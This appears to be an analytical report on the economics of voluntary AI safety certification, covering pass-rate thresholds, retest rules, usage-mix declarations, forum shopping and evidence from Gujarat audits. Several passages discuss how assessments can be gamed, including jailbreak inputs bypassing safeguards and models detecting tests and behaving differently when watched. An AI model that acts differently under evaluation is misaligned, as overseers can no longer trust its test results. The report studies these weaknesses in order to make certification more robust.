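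| What a failure costs | Time and audit fees | Repairs and delay | No penalty, but possible publicity | A lower tier |

Two leading developers have also let outside assessors into their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. According to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, the team has six members and Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

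Under these access agreements, assessors publish findings but don't issue certificates, so there is no pass rate. The agreements could still make it cheaper to apply for a certificate later, because outside experts would already have examined much of the evidence.

### Estimating the break-even bar

CEPA and Zeltser describe the ISO and AIUC-1 schemes but do not give prices, and Connecticut has not set a fee. Any estimate of C/R therefore has to start from assumptions.

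Staff time gives a rough lower limit for C. If one employee who costs $5,000 a week spends four weeks on an AIUC-1 application, the company spends $20,000. Two employees working for ten weeks would cost $100,000. The fees for the audit and the quarterly tests are extra.

The certificate's value, R, depends mostly on customers. Zeltser considers buyer demand the clearest reason to seek AIUC-1. If a customer worth $1 million in profit won't sign without a certificate, R is at least $1 million. If customers hardly notice the certificate, R could be close to zero. The table shows the break-even bar for a range of invented costs and values.

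| Cost of applying | Certificate worth $100,000 | Certificate worth $1 million | Certificate worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| $1 million | Nobody applies | 100% | 10% |

For drugs, estimates of the ratio of trial cost to the value of approval ranged from 0.5%, using Bates and colleagues' trial cost and a $10 billion approval, to about 15% in Tetenov's calculation for an average drug. The ratio for AI certificates could easily be within, below or above that range. Both the cost and the value of certification are much smaller than for drugs, but only their ratio matters.

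Experts disagree about the value of even the best-known certificate, ISO/IEC 42001. CEPA calls it AI's first global trust mark, while Papakonstantinou and colleagues give it their lowest score for signaling to the market. CEPA bases its view on the large companies that hold the certificate, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues base their score on a review of documents. Neither source measures whether certified companies sell more.

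The value could also rise quickly. Papakonstantinou and colleagues write that SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies protect customer data, became effectively mandatory when large customers began to require it from their suppliers. If that happened with an AI certificate, R would approach a developer's entire profit from those customers, much as it does with a licence. Unless C rose as well, a bar that had deterred weak developers would no longer do so.

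The same bar can deter a small developer and attract a large one. A company with ten times the sales may gain ten times as much from a certificate, but its audit probably won't cost ten times as much. Weak developers with large sales are therefore the most tempted to apply.

### Cheap second attempts

Tetenov showed that if running one drug trial loses money on average, so does running many. This assumes that every trial costs the same, but much of the work for an AI certificate may only need doing once, which would make repeat applications cost less than the first.

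Suppose a first application costs $100,000, including $90,000 for preparation that the developer can reuse, so each retest costs $10,000. The certificate is worth $1 million, and an unchanged weak system has a 5% chance of passing each time. On average, the developer loses $50,000 if it can make only one attempt, but gains about $24,000 if it can make up to three, stopping when it passes.

If testers tell a developer what went wrong, it can repair the whole problem and become a strong developer, or it can fix only the examples the testers found. A certifier that allows retests therefore needs to know whether the applicant has changed the system, and to use new tests.

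### Evidence that developers already have

In July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues argued that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, already produce much of the evidence a certifier would need. They list pre-release tests, monitoring logs, incident records and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. In their view, the remaining task is to put this evidence into a standard form and have someone independent check it.

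There is good reason to think the evidence exists. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of its models before release. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of deception, offensive hacking and other dangerous capabilities. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the dangers of automated research.

A developer that has already paid for such work won't count it as a cost of applying. Suppose it has spent $5 million on evaluations for its own purposes, an application would cost another $100,000, and the certificate is worth $10 million. Applying breaks even if the developer has a 1% chance of passing. If it had to buy all the evidence for the application, it would need a 51% chance. On average, a weak developer with a 5% chance of passing would gain $400,000 by applying with existing evidence, but lose $4.6 million if it had to buy all the evidence.

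Existing evidence creates another problem, because the developer has already seen it. In Tetenov's model, the risk of paying for data before knowing the result deters applicants. If a certifier accepts old test results, a developer can check them first and apply only when it expects to pass. It then gains R − C, so applying is worthwhile whenever R is greater than C, however strict the bar is.

Suppose each of the 60 borderline weak developers in the chatbot example has already made 300 attempts to get dangerous help from its own system. By luck, every attempt will have failed for about three developers, who can then apply knowing that their results meet the standard. With 100 attempts, about 22 could do so. The bar still limits how many weak developers qualify, but the cost no longer discourages those that do. A certifier can restore the deterrent by running new tests at the applicant's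 expense, as long as the applicant can't rehearse them.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues' argument is limited, however, because they compared certification frameworks without estimating what an application would cost. They also say that existing evidence would suffice only for the lowest tier. They criticise current evaluations for testing models in controlled settings instead of studying deployed systems, and warn that capable models are increasingly able to detect testing. A certifier that agreed with these criticisms would have to ask for new evidence, even from frontier developers.

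Checking existing evidence takes work too. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, then updated its review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. Someone has to pay for this kind of exchange, even if a charity pays instead of the developer.

Developers may also have to reveal information they would rather keep private. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that a company that documents its system's limitations gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue it a guide to its weaknesses. A risk that the company knew about but didn't address can do more damage than one it never acknowledged. Disclosure should be a greater burden for weak developers, because they have more to hide. A confidential assessment would reduce this burden for everyone, so a certifier that promises secrecy to attract applicants may also attract weak developers.

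### Whether weak developers pay more

The effort of applying could help keep weak developers out if they have to produce their evidence from scratch. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, show how much work this can take. They assessed a system that recognises emotions in faces, using a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Nobody was maintaining the original software, so they rebuilt it. Their datasets had too little information about age, race and other characteristics to test the system for fairness, so they had to adapt the datasets. They had time to cover only two of the catalogue's six areas.

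By the end, the system was more accurate and, by their own assessment, met the criteria in those two areas. Much of the effort had gone into improving the system. A bluffing developer would skip that work and gather only enough data and documents to apply, without fixing the faults they revealed. A weak developer could therefore apply and hope to pass for less than the full cost of becoming certifiable.

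If weak developers pay more to apply than strong ones, the certifier can use a more lenient bar. Suppose the certificate is worth $1 million and applying costs a strong developer $50,000. If a weak developer pays the same, its chance of passing must be below 5% to deter it from applying. The chatbot certifier would then need to require 300 clean attempts, and a strong system would pass 74% of the time. If applying costs the weak developer $300,000, any chance of passing below 30% will deter it. The certifier would then need only 120 clean attempts, and a strong system would pass 89% of the time.

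But a developer with little evidence may still be a good one, such as a small company with a safe product and no compliance department. CEPA expects small vendors to struggle to pay for consultants and auditors when they face both the ISO standard and a new European one, while large companies can afford them. A large developer may have years of test records for a system that still falls short.

In that case, the cost of applying can cause reversal. Suppose a small, strong developer would pay $300,000 to apply for a certificate worth $200,000 to it. It doesn't apply, even if it is certain to pass. A large, weak developer would pay only $50,000 to apply for a certificate worth $10 million to it. With a 4.9% chance of passing, it gains about $440,000 on average, so it applies. Helping small developers produce evidence would bring in more strong applicants, but it would also make bluffing cheaper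 for small, weak developers. Autischer and colleagues' experience suggests that this help would at least lead some of those weak developers to improve their systems.

When extra costs are low, a certifier has to rely more on a strict bar. A strict bar is easier to apply to AI than to drugs, because sending a chatbot another thousand prompts costs far less than recruiting another thousand patients. Suppose the break-even bar is 1%. A certifier that allows no failures needs 459 attempts, and the strong system passes only 63% of the time. If it instead makes 2,000 attempts and allows up to seven failures, the strong system passes about 99.9% of the time and the borderline weak system less than 0.1%. These odds assume that the attempts are independent and that the developer hasn't prepared its system for the particular prompts in the test.

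## How easily a weak developer can pass an AI safety assessment

A certifier can keep weak developers out by setting its bar below the break-even point, but only if weak developers pass as rarely as it intends. A stated error rate of 5% usually describes one test, run once, under conditions the certifier chose. Applicants can often influence those conditions, apply again or find another certifier. Each of these can raise the weak pass rate, a, above the stated rate.

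### What a clean run establishes

To certify with 95% confidence that a chatbot gives dangerous help less than 1% of the time, a certifier needs 299 tests without a failure, one fewer than in the original chatbot test. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) shows that n tests without a failure rule out any failure rate above 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the error rate the certifier accepts. At 95% confidence, the number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the maximum failure rate. A 5% limit takes 59 tests without a failure, a 0.1% limit takes 2,995 and a 0.01% limit takes 29,956.

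The certifier can also allow a few failures if it runs more tests. The table shows how many it needs for the 1% limit.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a strong system (1 failure in 1,000) passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

A borderline weak system passes about 5% of the time in every row, so the extra tests help only strong developers.

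Some failure limits are too strict to verify by testing alone. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the aviation standard for functions such as flight control, which allows at most one failure in a billion hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this standard would take about 340,000 years of operation without a failure. Aviation certifiers therefore also require a traceable record of how engineers developed the software. According to Levy and Perl, no major framework for regulating AI sets any numerical limit. Without a stated limit, a certifier can't determine how often it approves systems that fail more often than it would accept.

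A safety case has the same problem, because it has no numerical error rate. A certifier could estimate one by giving its reviewers safety cases with planted flaws and counting how many they approve. But to show with 95% confidence that reviewers approve fewer than 5% of flawed cases, they would have to reject 59 in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones.

Numerical tests can also be less informative than they look. The 5% figure assumes that each test is drawn independently from the situations the system will face, but testers may save work by rewording the same requests. If a certifier makes 300 attempts by writing 30 dangerous requests in ten different ways, and the chatbot gives in to either all versions of a request or none, the certifier has in effect run only 30 tests. A system that gives in to 1 request in 100 would then pass 74% of the time.

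Real chatbots can respond inconsistently to harmful requests. Levy and Perl cite evidence that small changes in format make leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. A developer could therefore pass if its system does well with the certifier's format, even if the system does badly with the formats customers use.

The certifier also has to decide what counts as one test. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers using specially written inputs could still get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. The same system would then have a failure rate of about 7% per attempt or 50% per attacker, so a weak developer would much prefer the certifier to count attempts.

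### Who chooses the test conditions

A system's failure rate depends on what people use it for. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous help in response to 0.2% of dangerous requests in English and 3% of those in other languages. If 40% of the requests it receives are in other languages, its overall failure rate is 1.32%, and it has a 2% chance of passing 299 tests. If its developer tells the certifier that the share is only 10%, and the certifier picks tests to match, the same chatbot has a measured failure rate of 0.48% and a 24% chance of passing.

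Certifiers may have to rely on developers to report how their systems are used, because developers know their customers better. deVadoss proposes that each certificate state the mix of uses it covers. The developer would later pay a penalty based on the square of the difference between the declared mix and real traffic.

A penalty based on the square of the shift deters large lies but leaves small ones profitable. For example, suppose a developer gains an average of $1,000 for each percentage point by which it shifts the declared mix, and the penalty is $100 times the square of the shift. A 20-point shift gains $20,000 and costs $40,000, but a 5-point shift gains $5,000 and costs only $2,500. If the certifier doubles the penalty, the most profitable shift falls from 5 points to 2.5. deVadoss proves more generally that no finite penalty makes a developer completely honest as long as shifting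 the mix would improve its chance of passing, but a larger penalty puts a tighter limit on how much extra failure a developer can hide behind the certificate.

deVadoss tested the idea on 500 simulated systems with eight uses each. The limit was a 5% failure rate, and the certifier allowed up to 11 failures in 400 tests. In 421 of the 500 cases, the system really failed too often. With honest declarations, these systems passed 0.2% of the time. When developers could misdeclare the mix for free, they passed 46% of the time. With a penalty weight of five times the value of the certificate, the figure fell to 1.2%, and with a weight of ten it returned to 0.2%.

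The penalty could deter honest developers from joining a voluntary scheme. The certifier calculates it by comparing the declared mix with real uses one at a time, and no single use matches a mix, so even an honest developer has to pay. With the mixes in these simulations and a weight of ten, an honest developer would pay on average nearly eight times what the certificate is worth, so none would apply. The certifier could solve this by refunding the penalty for a perfectly accurate declaration. The refund would depend only on the real traffic, so it wouldn't give developers a new reason to lie.

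Someone also has to monitor that traffic, and deVadoss suggests cloud platforms and app stores, which already observe much of it. A developer that runs its own service would have to give the certifier access to its logs. Language models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so deVadoss would secretly draw the test cases from real use.

A system can pass on an honest declaration and still be dangerous in a minority of uses. In another of deVadoss's examples, a system fails 15% of the time for 1% of its users and 2% of the time for everyone else. Its overall failure rate is 2.13%, well below the 5% limit. It passes 85% of the time with 400 tests and almost always with 1,600, because more tests only confirm that the average is acceptable. To certify the small group separately, the certifier needs 312 tests from that group, or 31,200 in all if it samples users at random. It could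 run just the 312 if it could identify those users or write requests like theirs, but it would first have to know that the group existed. A weak developer that knew about the group would have no reason to disclose it.

### Several requirements at once

Most certifiers have more than one requirement. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out when a regulator can deter every non-compliant developer and still attract every compliant one. In their model, the regulator sees only how a system behaves. Developers pay a fee to enter the market, and their test results determine how much they may earn, up to a cap. They apply if they expect to earn more than the fee.

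A system's evidence distribution gives the probability of each result it could produce in testing. Singh and colleagues prove that a rule can sort developers perfectly if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, so a system exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant. In a convex set, any mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant.

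Convexity is needed because a rule that deters two non-compliant developers also deters a developer that mixes their systems. Suppose a developer answers half its requests with one of their systems and half with the other. Its expected earnings are at most the average of theirs, so if neither of them can expect to recover the fee, it can't either. If the mixture is compliant, the rule has excluded a developer it should have attracted.

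A developer can sometimes pass a checklist of safety limits by combining two models that would each fail it. Suppose the certifier requires a failure rate below 1% for weapons requests and also for hacking requests. One model fails on 0.1% of weapons requests and 1.3% of hacking requests, and another has these rates the other way round, so neither meets both limits. But a developer that sends each request to one of the two at random has a failure rate of 0.7% in both subjects. With 20,000 tests in each subject, either model alone would almost certainly fail the assessment and the mixture would almost certainly pass. This can't happen with a single limit on dangerous help, because mixing two systems that each fail at least 1% of the time always gives another that does.

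Singh and colleagues regard mixing the two models as a way to get round the rules without improving either model. Whether they are right depends on the certifier's aim. If the certifier cares about how often the service as a whole gives dangerous help in each subject, the mixture meets the standard. But if the developer permanently assigns each customer to one model, half get a system that fails too often on hacking and the other half get one that fails too often on weapons.

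Checklists can also sort developers badly without any mixing. Suppose the certifier requires 299 clean tests in each subject. A system that never fails on weapons but fails on exactly 1% of hacking requests is non-compliant, and it has a 5% chance of passing. A system that fails on 0.9% of requests in both subjects is compliant, but it has only about a 0.45% chance because it could fail either set of tests. If the break-even chance of passing is 2%, the weak developer applies and the strong one stays away, even though both face the same cost and gain. The drug models rule out this reversal because they measure quality on a single scale. But the reversal affects only strong developers that are close to several limits at once. A system that fails 0.1% of the time in both subjects would have a 55% chance of passing.

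As one remedy, Singh and colleagues suggest treating every mixture of non-compliant systems as non-compliant. In the weapons and hacking example, the two failure rates would then have to add up to less than 1%. This keeps out the mixture but also rejects a single model that fails 0.6% of the time in each subject. Another remedy is to limit a weighted average of the rates, which lets developers offset a poor result in one subject with a good result in the other.

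Singh and colleagues also tested their approach on Waterbirds, a set of pictures used to check whether software recognises birds or merely their surroundings. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well by relying on the background. The non-compliant developer used ordinary training, which tends to produce this fault, and the compliant one used a method that reduces it. The entry fee was 15 and the cap on earnings was 250, so the break-even point was 6%. After 300 pictures used to set up the test, the compliant developer's permitted earnings grew to the cap, while the non-compliant developer never recovered its fee. Most of the difference came from hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

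The regulator in this experiment had a large advantage. It defined the prohibited systems as mixtures of the non-compliant model and random guessing, so it knew exactly which fault to look for. A real certifier would have to detect weak systems it had never seen. The experiment also had no developers deciding whether to apply, so it tested the payment rule but not how developers would respond to it.

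### Trying again

If an unchanged weak system has probability a of passing each time and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − a)^k. If the bar lets such a system pass 5% of the time, that chance is 14% after three attempts, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty.

Repeating the assessment mostly helps developers that are close to the standard. In ten tries, a chatbot that fails 3% of the time would have about a 0.1% chance of earning a certificate from the 299-test assessment and about a 39% chance from the more lenient 100-test assessment. A developer with several versions of a weak system can get the same advantage by submitting each version once.

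Good developers need to reapply when they update their systems, so the simplest answer, banning second applications, would block them too. deVadoss compares three rules for handling reapplications.

- Under the reset rule, every application faces the same 5% bar.
- Under the halving rule, the bar is 2.5% for the first application, 1.25% for the next and so on. The total chance of a false certificate never exceeds 5%, however many times the developer applies.
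- Under the investing rule, each developer has an error budget. It spends part of the budget whenever it applies and earns some back whenever it gets a certificate.

deVadoss simulated developers that applied 24 times each. On average, 70% of the systems they submitted failed 2% of the time, well within the 5% limit, and the rest were exactly at the limit and so unacceptable. Each application involved 400 tests.

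| Rule | Share of acceptable systems certified | Chance of at least one false certificate | Average number of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 21% | 1% | 3.6 |
| Reset | 94% | 23% | 16.0 |
| Investing | 92% | 34% | 15.9 |

The investing rule does slightly worse than the reset rule in every column, but it guarantees that no more than roughly 5% of all certificates are false, whatever systems developers submit. A developer with only unacceptable systems therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a certificate. Under the reset rule, this developer's chance could reach 71% after 24 applications. This makes the investing rule much better at discouraging developers that are always weak. It offers less protection against a developer that builds up its budget with good systems and then uses it on a bad one.

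The halving rule performs badly here largely because the number of tests stays at 400. As the bar gets stricter, even a perfect run of 400 eventually isn't enough. A certifier could run more tests. For the chatbot with a 1% limit, the halving rule requires 368 clean tests for the first application, 437 for the second and 988 for the tenth. Each further application adds about 69 tests. The strong system would have only a 37% chance of getting through 988 tests without a failure, so the certifier would also need to allow some failures and run even more tests. That may be practical for a chatbot, but not if experts have to judge every answer.

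None of these rules works if a developer can start again under another name. deVadoss suggests giving each company a single error budget, which it could divide among its products as it likes. The certifier would then have to recognise companies that apply through subsidiaries and know about applications to other certifiers. If five certifiers each apply a 5% bar and don't share their records, a borderline developer that tries them all has a 23% chance of being certified by at least one.

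### Choosing the certifier

A weak developer doesn't have to try every certifier if it knows which one is the most lenient. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes a market in which lenient certifiers can end up with the best applicants rather than the worst. In the model, the owner of a technology wants users to adopt it and chooses an organisation to endorse it. Some of these organisations are more sympathetic to owners and others to users. The owner can also make the technology more appealing by offering users concessions, such as cheaper licences.

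Lerner and Tirole find that owners of more attractive technologies choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions. If users already like a technology, a weak endorsement is enough to persuade them, but the owner of a less attractive one needs a certifier that users trust to be tough. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) offers some evidence for this, finding that higher-quality standards tended to go with organisations friendlier to owners, and that these organisations demanded fewer concessions.

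If AI certification worked in the same way, well-known developers would choose lenient certifiers because customers already trusted these developers, and unknown developers would need strict ones. But a system that customers trust can still fall short of the safety standard. The argument also depends on buyers knowing how strict each certifier is. If they see only a seal, the most lenient certifier's seal is worth as much as any other, and weak developers will choose that certifier. Developers that mainly want a legal benefit like the one in Connecticut's pilot will also choose the most lenient certifier, because the benefit doesn't depend on what buyers think of the verifier.

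A certifier therefore has to please both users and technology owners. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *Certifying New Technologies*, show that in a simple setting a certifier's endorsement is effective only if the certifier gives enough weight to users' interests. Doing so makes people trust the endorsement, but may also drive away the owners whose technologies the certifier wants to certify.

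### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own assessors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants stayed in the usual system, and the experiment changed four things about the system for the rest.

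- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings matched those of the engineers.

The engineers also checked some plants in the usual system, where 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant met the pollution limit. That is a share of all readings, so it must have been higher among those that should have shown a violation. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For dust and soot, 73% of the auditors' readings in the usual system were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings, according to Duflo and colleagues' report for the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation,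 which helped fund the work.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Duflo and colleagues also found that auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest when the plant neither chose nor paid them. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

The old system already had rules against cheating. Auditors needed qualifications and a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But the regulator rarely checked their work. Accrediting AI assessors is therefore unlikely to prevent cheating unless someone also repeats some of their tests.

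Prices suggest that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $500, for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. The market was hiding bad plants and also driving out good auditors. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses because, they told Duflo and colleagues, they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

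A model in a 2012 draft by Duflo and colleagues shows how a false report can cost less than an honest one. An auditor who lies loses all future business if the regulator finds out, but also gains a reputation for leniency that attracts clients. With invented numbers, an auditor might have future business worth 1 million rupees and gain another 20,000 from being known as lenient. If the chance of being caught is 1%, lying loses the auditor 10,000 rupees of future business on average, so the auditor can sell a false report for 10,000 less than an honest one. If the chance is 20%, the average loss is 200,000, and the auditor must charge 180,000 more than for an honest report. At that price, many plants would rather clean up or pay a fine.

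The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the accuracy payments in the second year had a separate effect. The new fee averaged 45,000 rupees, nearly twice what plants usually paid, so part of the improvement may have come from auditors having a better-paid job to lose.

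AI schemes have some of the same weaknesses. An applicant for AIUC-1 chooses its auditor, although AIUC runs the technical tests itself. Connecticut could assign developers to verifiers at random, but it would first have to set a common definition of acceptable risk, or developers would face different standards by chance. Random assignment might also deter strong developers that want an assessor with particular expertise or one they trust with confidential information.

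The Gujarat audits were compulsory, so they are limited evidence about who would apply for a voluntary certificate. About 30% of the plants sent in no report in a typical year, often claiming that the rules didn't apply to them, and the new system made no clear difference to that share. A plant that faced an honest auditor had to clean up or risk a penalty, either for its pollution or for not reporting, whereas a weak AI developer that faced an honest assessor could choose not to apply.

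## When strong developers can do without the certificate

A voluntary certificate can be worth much more to some developers than to others. A developer that customers already trust may gain so little from it that it doesn't apply, even if it would almost certainly pass. Reversal, which the drug models rule out, is therefore possible even when every developer pays the same to apply.

### The condition for reversal

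Let Rw be the value of the certificate to a weak developer and Rs its value to a strong one. The weak developer applies if aRw is greater than C, and the strong developer stays out if bRs is less than C. Reversal therefore requires

aRw > C > bRs.

A cost can satisfy this only if aRw > bRs, or equivalently Rw/Rs > b/a. The ratio of the weak developer's potential gain to the strong developer's must be larger than b/a, the strong developer's advantage in passing.

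Suppose applying costs $1 million, and the certificate is worth $5 million to a weak developer or a little-known strong one, but only $0.8 million to a strong developer that customers already trust. The table shows each developer's average gain from applying.

| | Strict bar (a = 5%, b = 90%) | Lenient bar (a = 30%, b = 98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak developer | −$0.75 million | +$0.5 million |
| Strong, little-known developer | +$3.5 million | +$3.9 million |
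| Strong, trusted developer | −$0.28 million | −$0.22 million |

The certificate is worth 6.25 times as much to the weak developer as to the trusted one. Under the strict bar, a strong developer is 18 times as likely to pass as a weak one, so any application cost that attracts the weak developer also attracts the trusted one. Under the lenient bar, a strong developer is only 3.3 times as likely to pass, so any cost between about $0.8 million and $1.5 million would attract the weak developer and deter the trusted one. Adding a fee could raise the cost above that range and deter the weak developer too, but it wouldn't attract the trusted one.

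Loosening the bar generally lowers b/a, because strong developers already pass most of the time and their pass rate has less room to rise. In the chatbot test, cutting the attempts from 300 to 100 lowered the ratio from 15 to about 2.5. If an audit covers only management and both kinds of developer pass equally often, the ratio is 1, and reversal is possible even if the certificate is only slightly more valuable to weak developers than to strong ones. A longer test raises the ratio, which is over 1,000 with 2,000 attempts and up to seven failures allowed.

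A looser bar improves strong developers' chances of getting the certificate, but it can still drive them away by making the certificate less valuable. In the example, a strong developer whose certificate is worth $1.2 million would apply under either bar. If the looser bar also cuts the value of every certificate by 20%, that developer's certificate is worth $0.96 million and it stops applying, while the weak developer, whose certificate falls to $4 million, still applies.

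### Why a trusted developer gains less

The values in the example could come from what buyers already believe. Suppose a developer earns $10 million more when buyers are sure its system is strong than when they are sure it is weak, and its profit rises in proportion to their confidence. If buyers think a little-known developer has a 50% chance of being strong, a certificate they treat as proof adds $5 million to its profit. If they think a trusted developer has a 92% chance, the same certificate adds only $0.8 million.

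A strong and a weak developer with the same reputation would get the same price as each other, whether both are certified or both are not. The strong one is more likely to pass, so it will be at least as willing to apply. Reversal therefore requires reputation to correlate with quality, so that most strong developers are trusted and most weak ones are not. In the earlier illustration of reversal, only 5 of 40 strong developers applied. For reputation to explain this, the other 35 would all have to be well known for safety.

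Reputation may be a poor guide to the safety of AI systems, because customers mostly see how useful a system is. Well-known developers such as Google and OpenAI hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so those still have some value to them despite their fame. But they might gain less from a certificate for behaviour, especially if outside assessors already publish findings about their models.

### When buyers notice

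If customers learn that weak developers are getting certificates, they will pay less for certified systems. The weak developer in the example breaks even under the lenient bar when its certificate is worth about $3.3 million, so weak developers stop applying if the certificate loses more than a third of its $5 million value.

This correction works well if every certified developer is weak, since nobody would pay extra for a certificate that they knew only weak developers held. It is less reliable when some strong developers apply too. R is the difference between the prices of systems with and without a certificate, and buyers may also start to pay less for those without one. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim (2019) model this effect in *Welfare Effects of Certification under Latent Adverse Selection*. When some high-quality sellers get certificates, the average quality of the uncertified goods falls,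 and so does their price. High-quality sellers that failed the test by chance may then stop selling. In this model, certification can leave society worse off even if it is free and no low-quality seller passes.

The same fall in the uncertified price can keep weak developers applying. Suppose there are 50 little-known developers, half of them strong, and 50 trusted developers, of which 46 are strong. Buyers know these proportions but not which developers are strong. Costs, pass rates and profits are the same as before, and buyers don't think less of a trusted developer for having no certificate. Trusted developers then don't apply under either bar, because even proof of quality would add only $0.8 million.

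| | Strict bar | Lenient bar |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known developers that apply | 25 strong | 25 strong, 25 weak |
| Share of certified developers that are strong | 100% | 77% |
| Share of uncertified little-known developers that are strong | 9% | 3% |
| Value of the certificate to a little-known developer | $9.1 million | $7.4 million |
| Weak developer's average gain from applying | −$0.5 million | +$1.2 million |

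Buyers value the certificate less under the lenient bar, but it is still worth $7.4 million because almost every little-known developer without one is weak. All 25 weak developers therefore keep applying. Half of the applicants are now strong, compared with 92% of the developers that never applied, so the reversal persists even though buyers know the bar is lenient and account for it.

Buyers who know the developers' reputations can allow for this. Those who look only for the certificate have a 77% chance of choosing a strong developer, compared with 92% if they chose an uncertified but trusted one. Under the strict bar, certified developers are the safer choice.

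### When buyers don't notice

Buyers may also not learn that the certificate has become less reliable. Creane and colleagues point out that buyers of organic or fair-trade goods often can't judge a producer's claims even after using the product. Most chatbot customers likewise can't tell whether the chatbot would give dangerous help, because they never ask for any. The TRUSTe privacy seal is a well-known suspected case of reversal, and visitors to websites that carried it could seldom see what the sites did with their data.

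An official description may not help buyers judge a certificate. Haupt, Immorlica and Lucier (2023), in *Certification Design for a Competitive Market*, note that what buyers rationally believe about a certificate can differ from what its description promises. They cite several studies which found that the descriptions of voluntary carbon credits might not match the credits' real effect on emissions. If buyers took such descriptions at face value, they would keep paying for the certificate, and weak sellers would have no reason to stop applying.

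Large customers have more reason to check, and they can ask for more than the certificate. Chopra, in *Employer Competition and Certification*, models employers who set the test result that job applicants need. A high standard can drive out weaker applicants if the tests are informative and costly enough. But an employer that sets the standard too high may lose good applicants to a less demanding rival, and a company buying AI systems could lose good suppliers in the same way.

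Some of the certificate's value, such as the legal benefit in Connecticut's pilot, may not depend on buyers' opinions. In the earlier illustration, that benefit was worth twice as much to a weak developer as to one that faced fewer claims. A ratio of 2 is too small to cause reversal when strong developers are 3.3 times as likely as weak ones to pass, but it would be large enough if the assessment hardly distinguished between them.

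A procurement rule also keeps R high whatever buyers believe. If a government agency buys only from certified developers, a weak developer that could win a $5 million contract has the same reason to apply no matter how many weak developers are already certified. But the rule gives trusted developers a reason to apply too, because they can no longer win the contract on reputation alone. If the contract is worth as much to them, dilution is the likely result. Reversal is still possible if trusted developers have little interest in selling to the government.

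### Why silence can look bad

So far the trusted developers have lost nothing by staying out, but a well-known argument in economics, called unravelling, implies that they should lose a great deal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can't lie about the number, but can say as little as they like. If the seller says there are at least six, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said at least seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to reveal the number.

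Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full truth would. A buyer who understands how salesmen behave is right on average, so the buyer's estimates can't be too high for some products unless they are too low for others. Since none are too low, they must all be correct, and the salesman hides nothing that matters. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

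Reversal could disappear if buyers of AI systems expected all 50 trusted developers in the example to apply under the lenient bar. About 45 of the 46 strong ones would pass, so only about a quarter of the trusted developers without a certificate would be strong. Buyers would be as sceptical of a trusted developer that stayed out as of one that had failed. The certificate would then be worth about $7.3 million to that developer instead of $0.8 million, so it would apply.

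Much milder suspicion might be enough to make a strong developer apply. In the first example, the strong, trusted developer would apply if going without a certificate reduced its profit by a little over $220,000. The same developers could therefore all apply or all stay out, depending on what buyers infer from a missing certificate.

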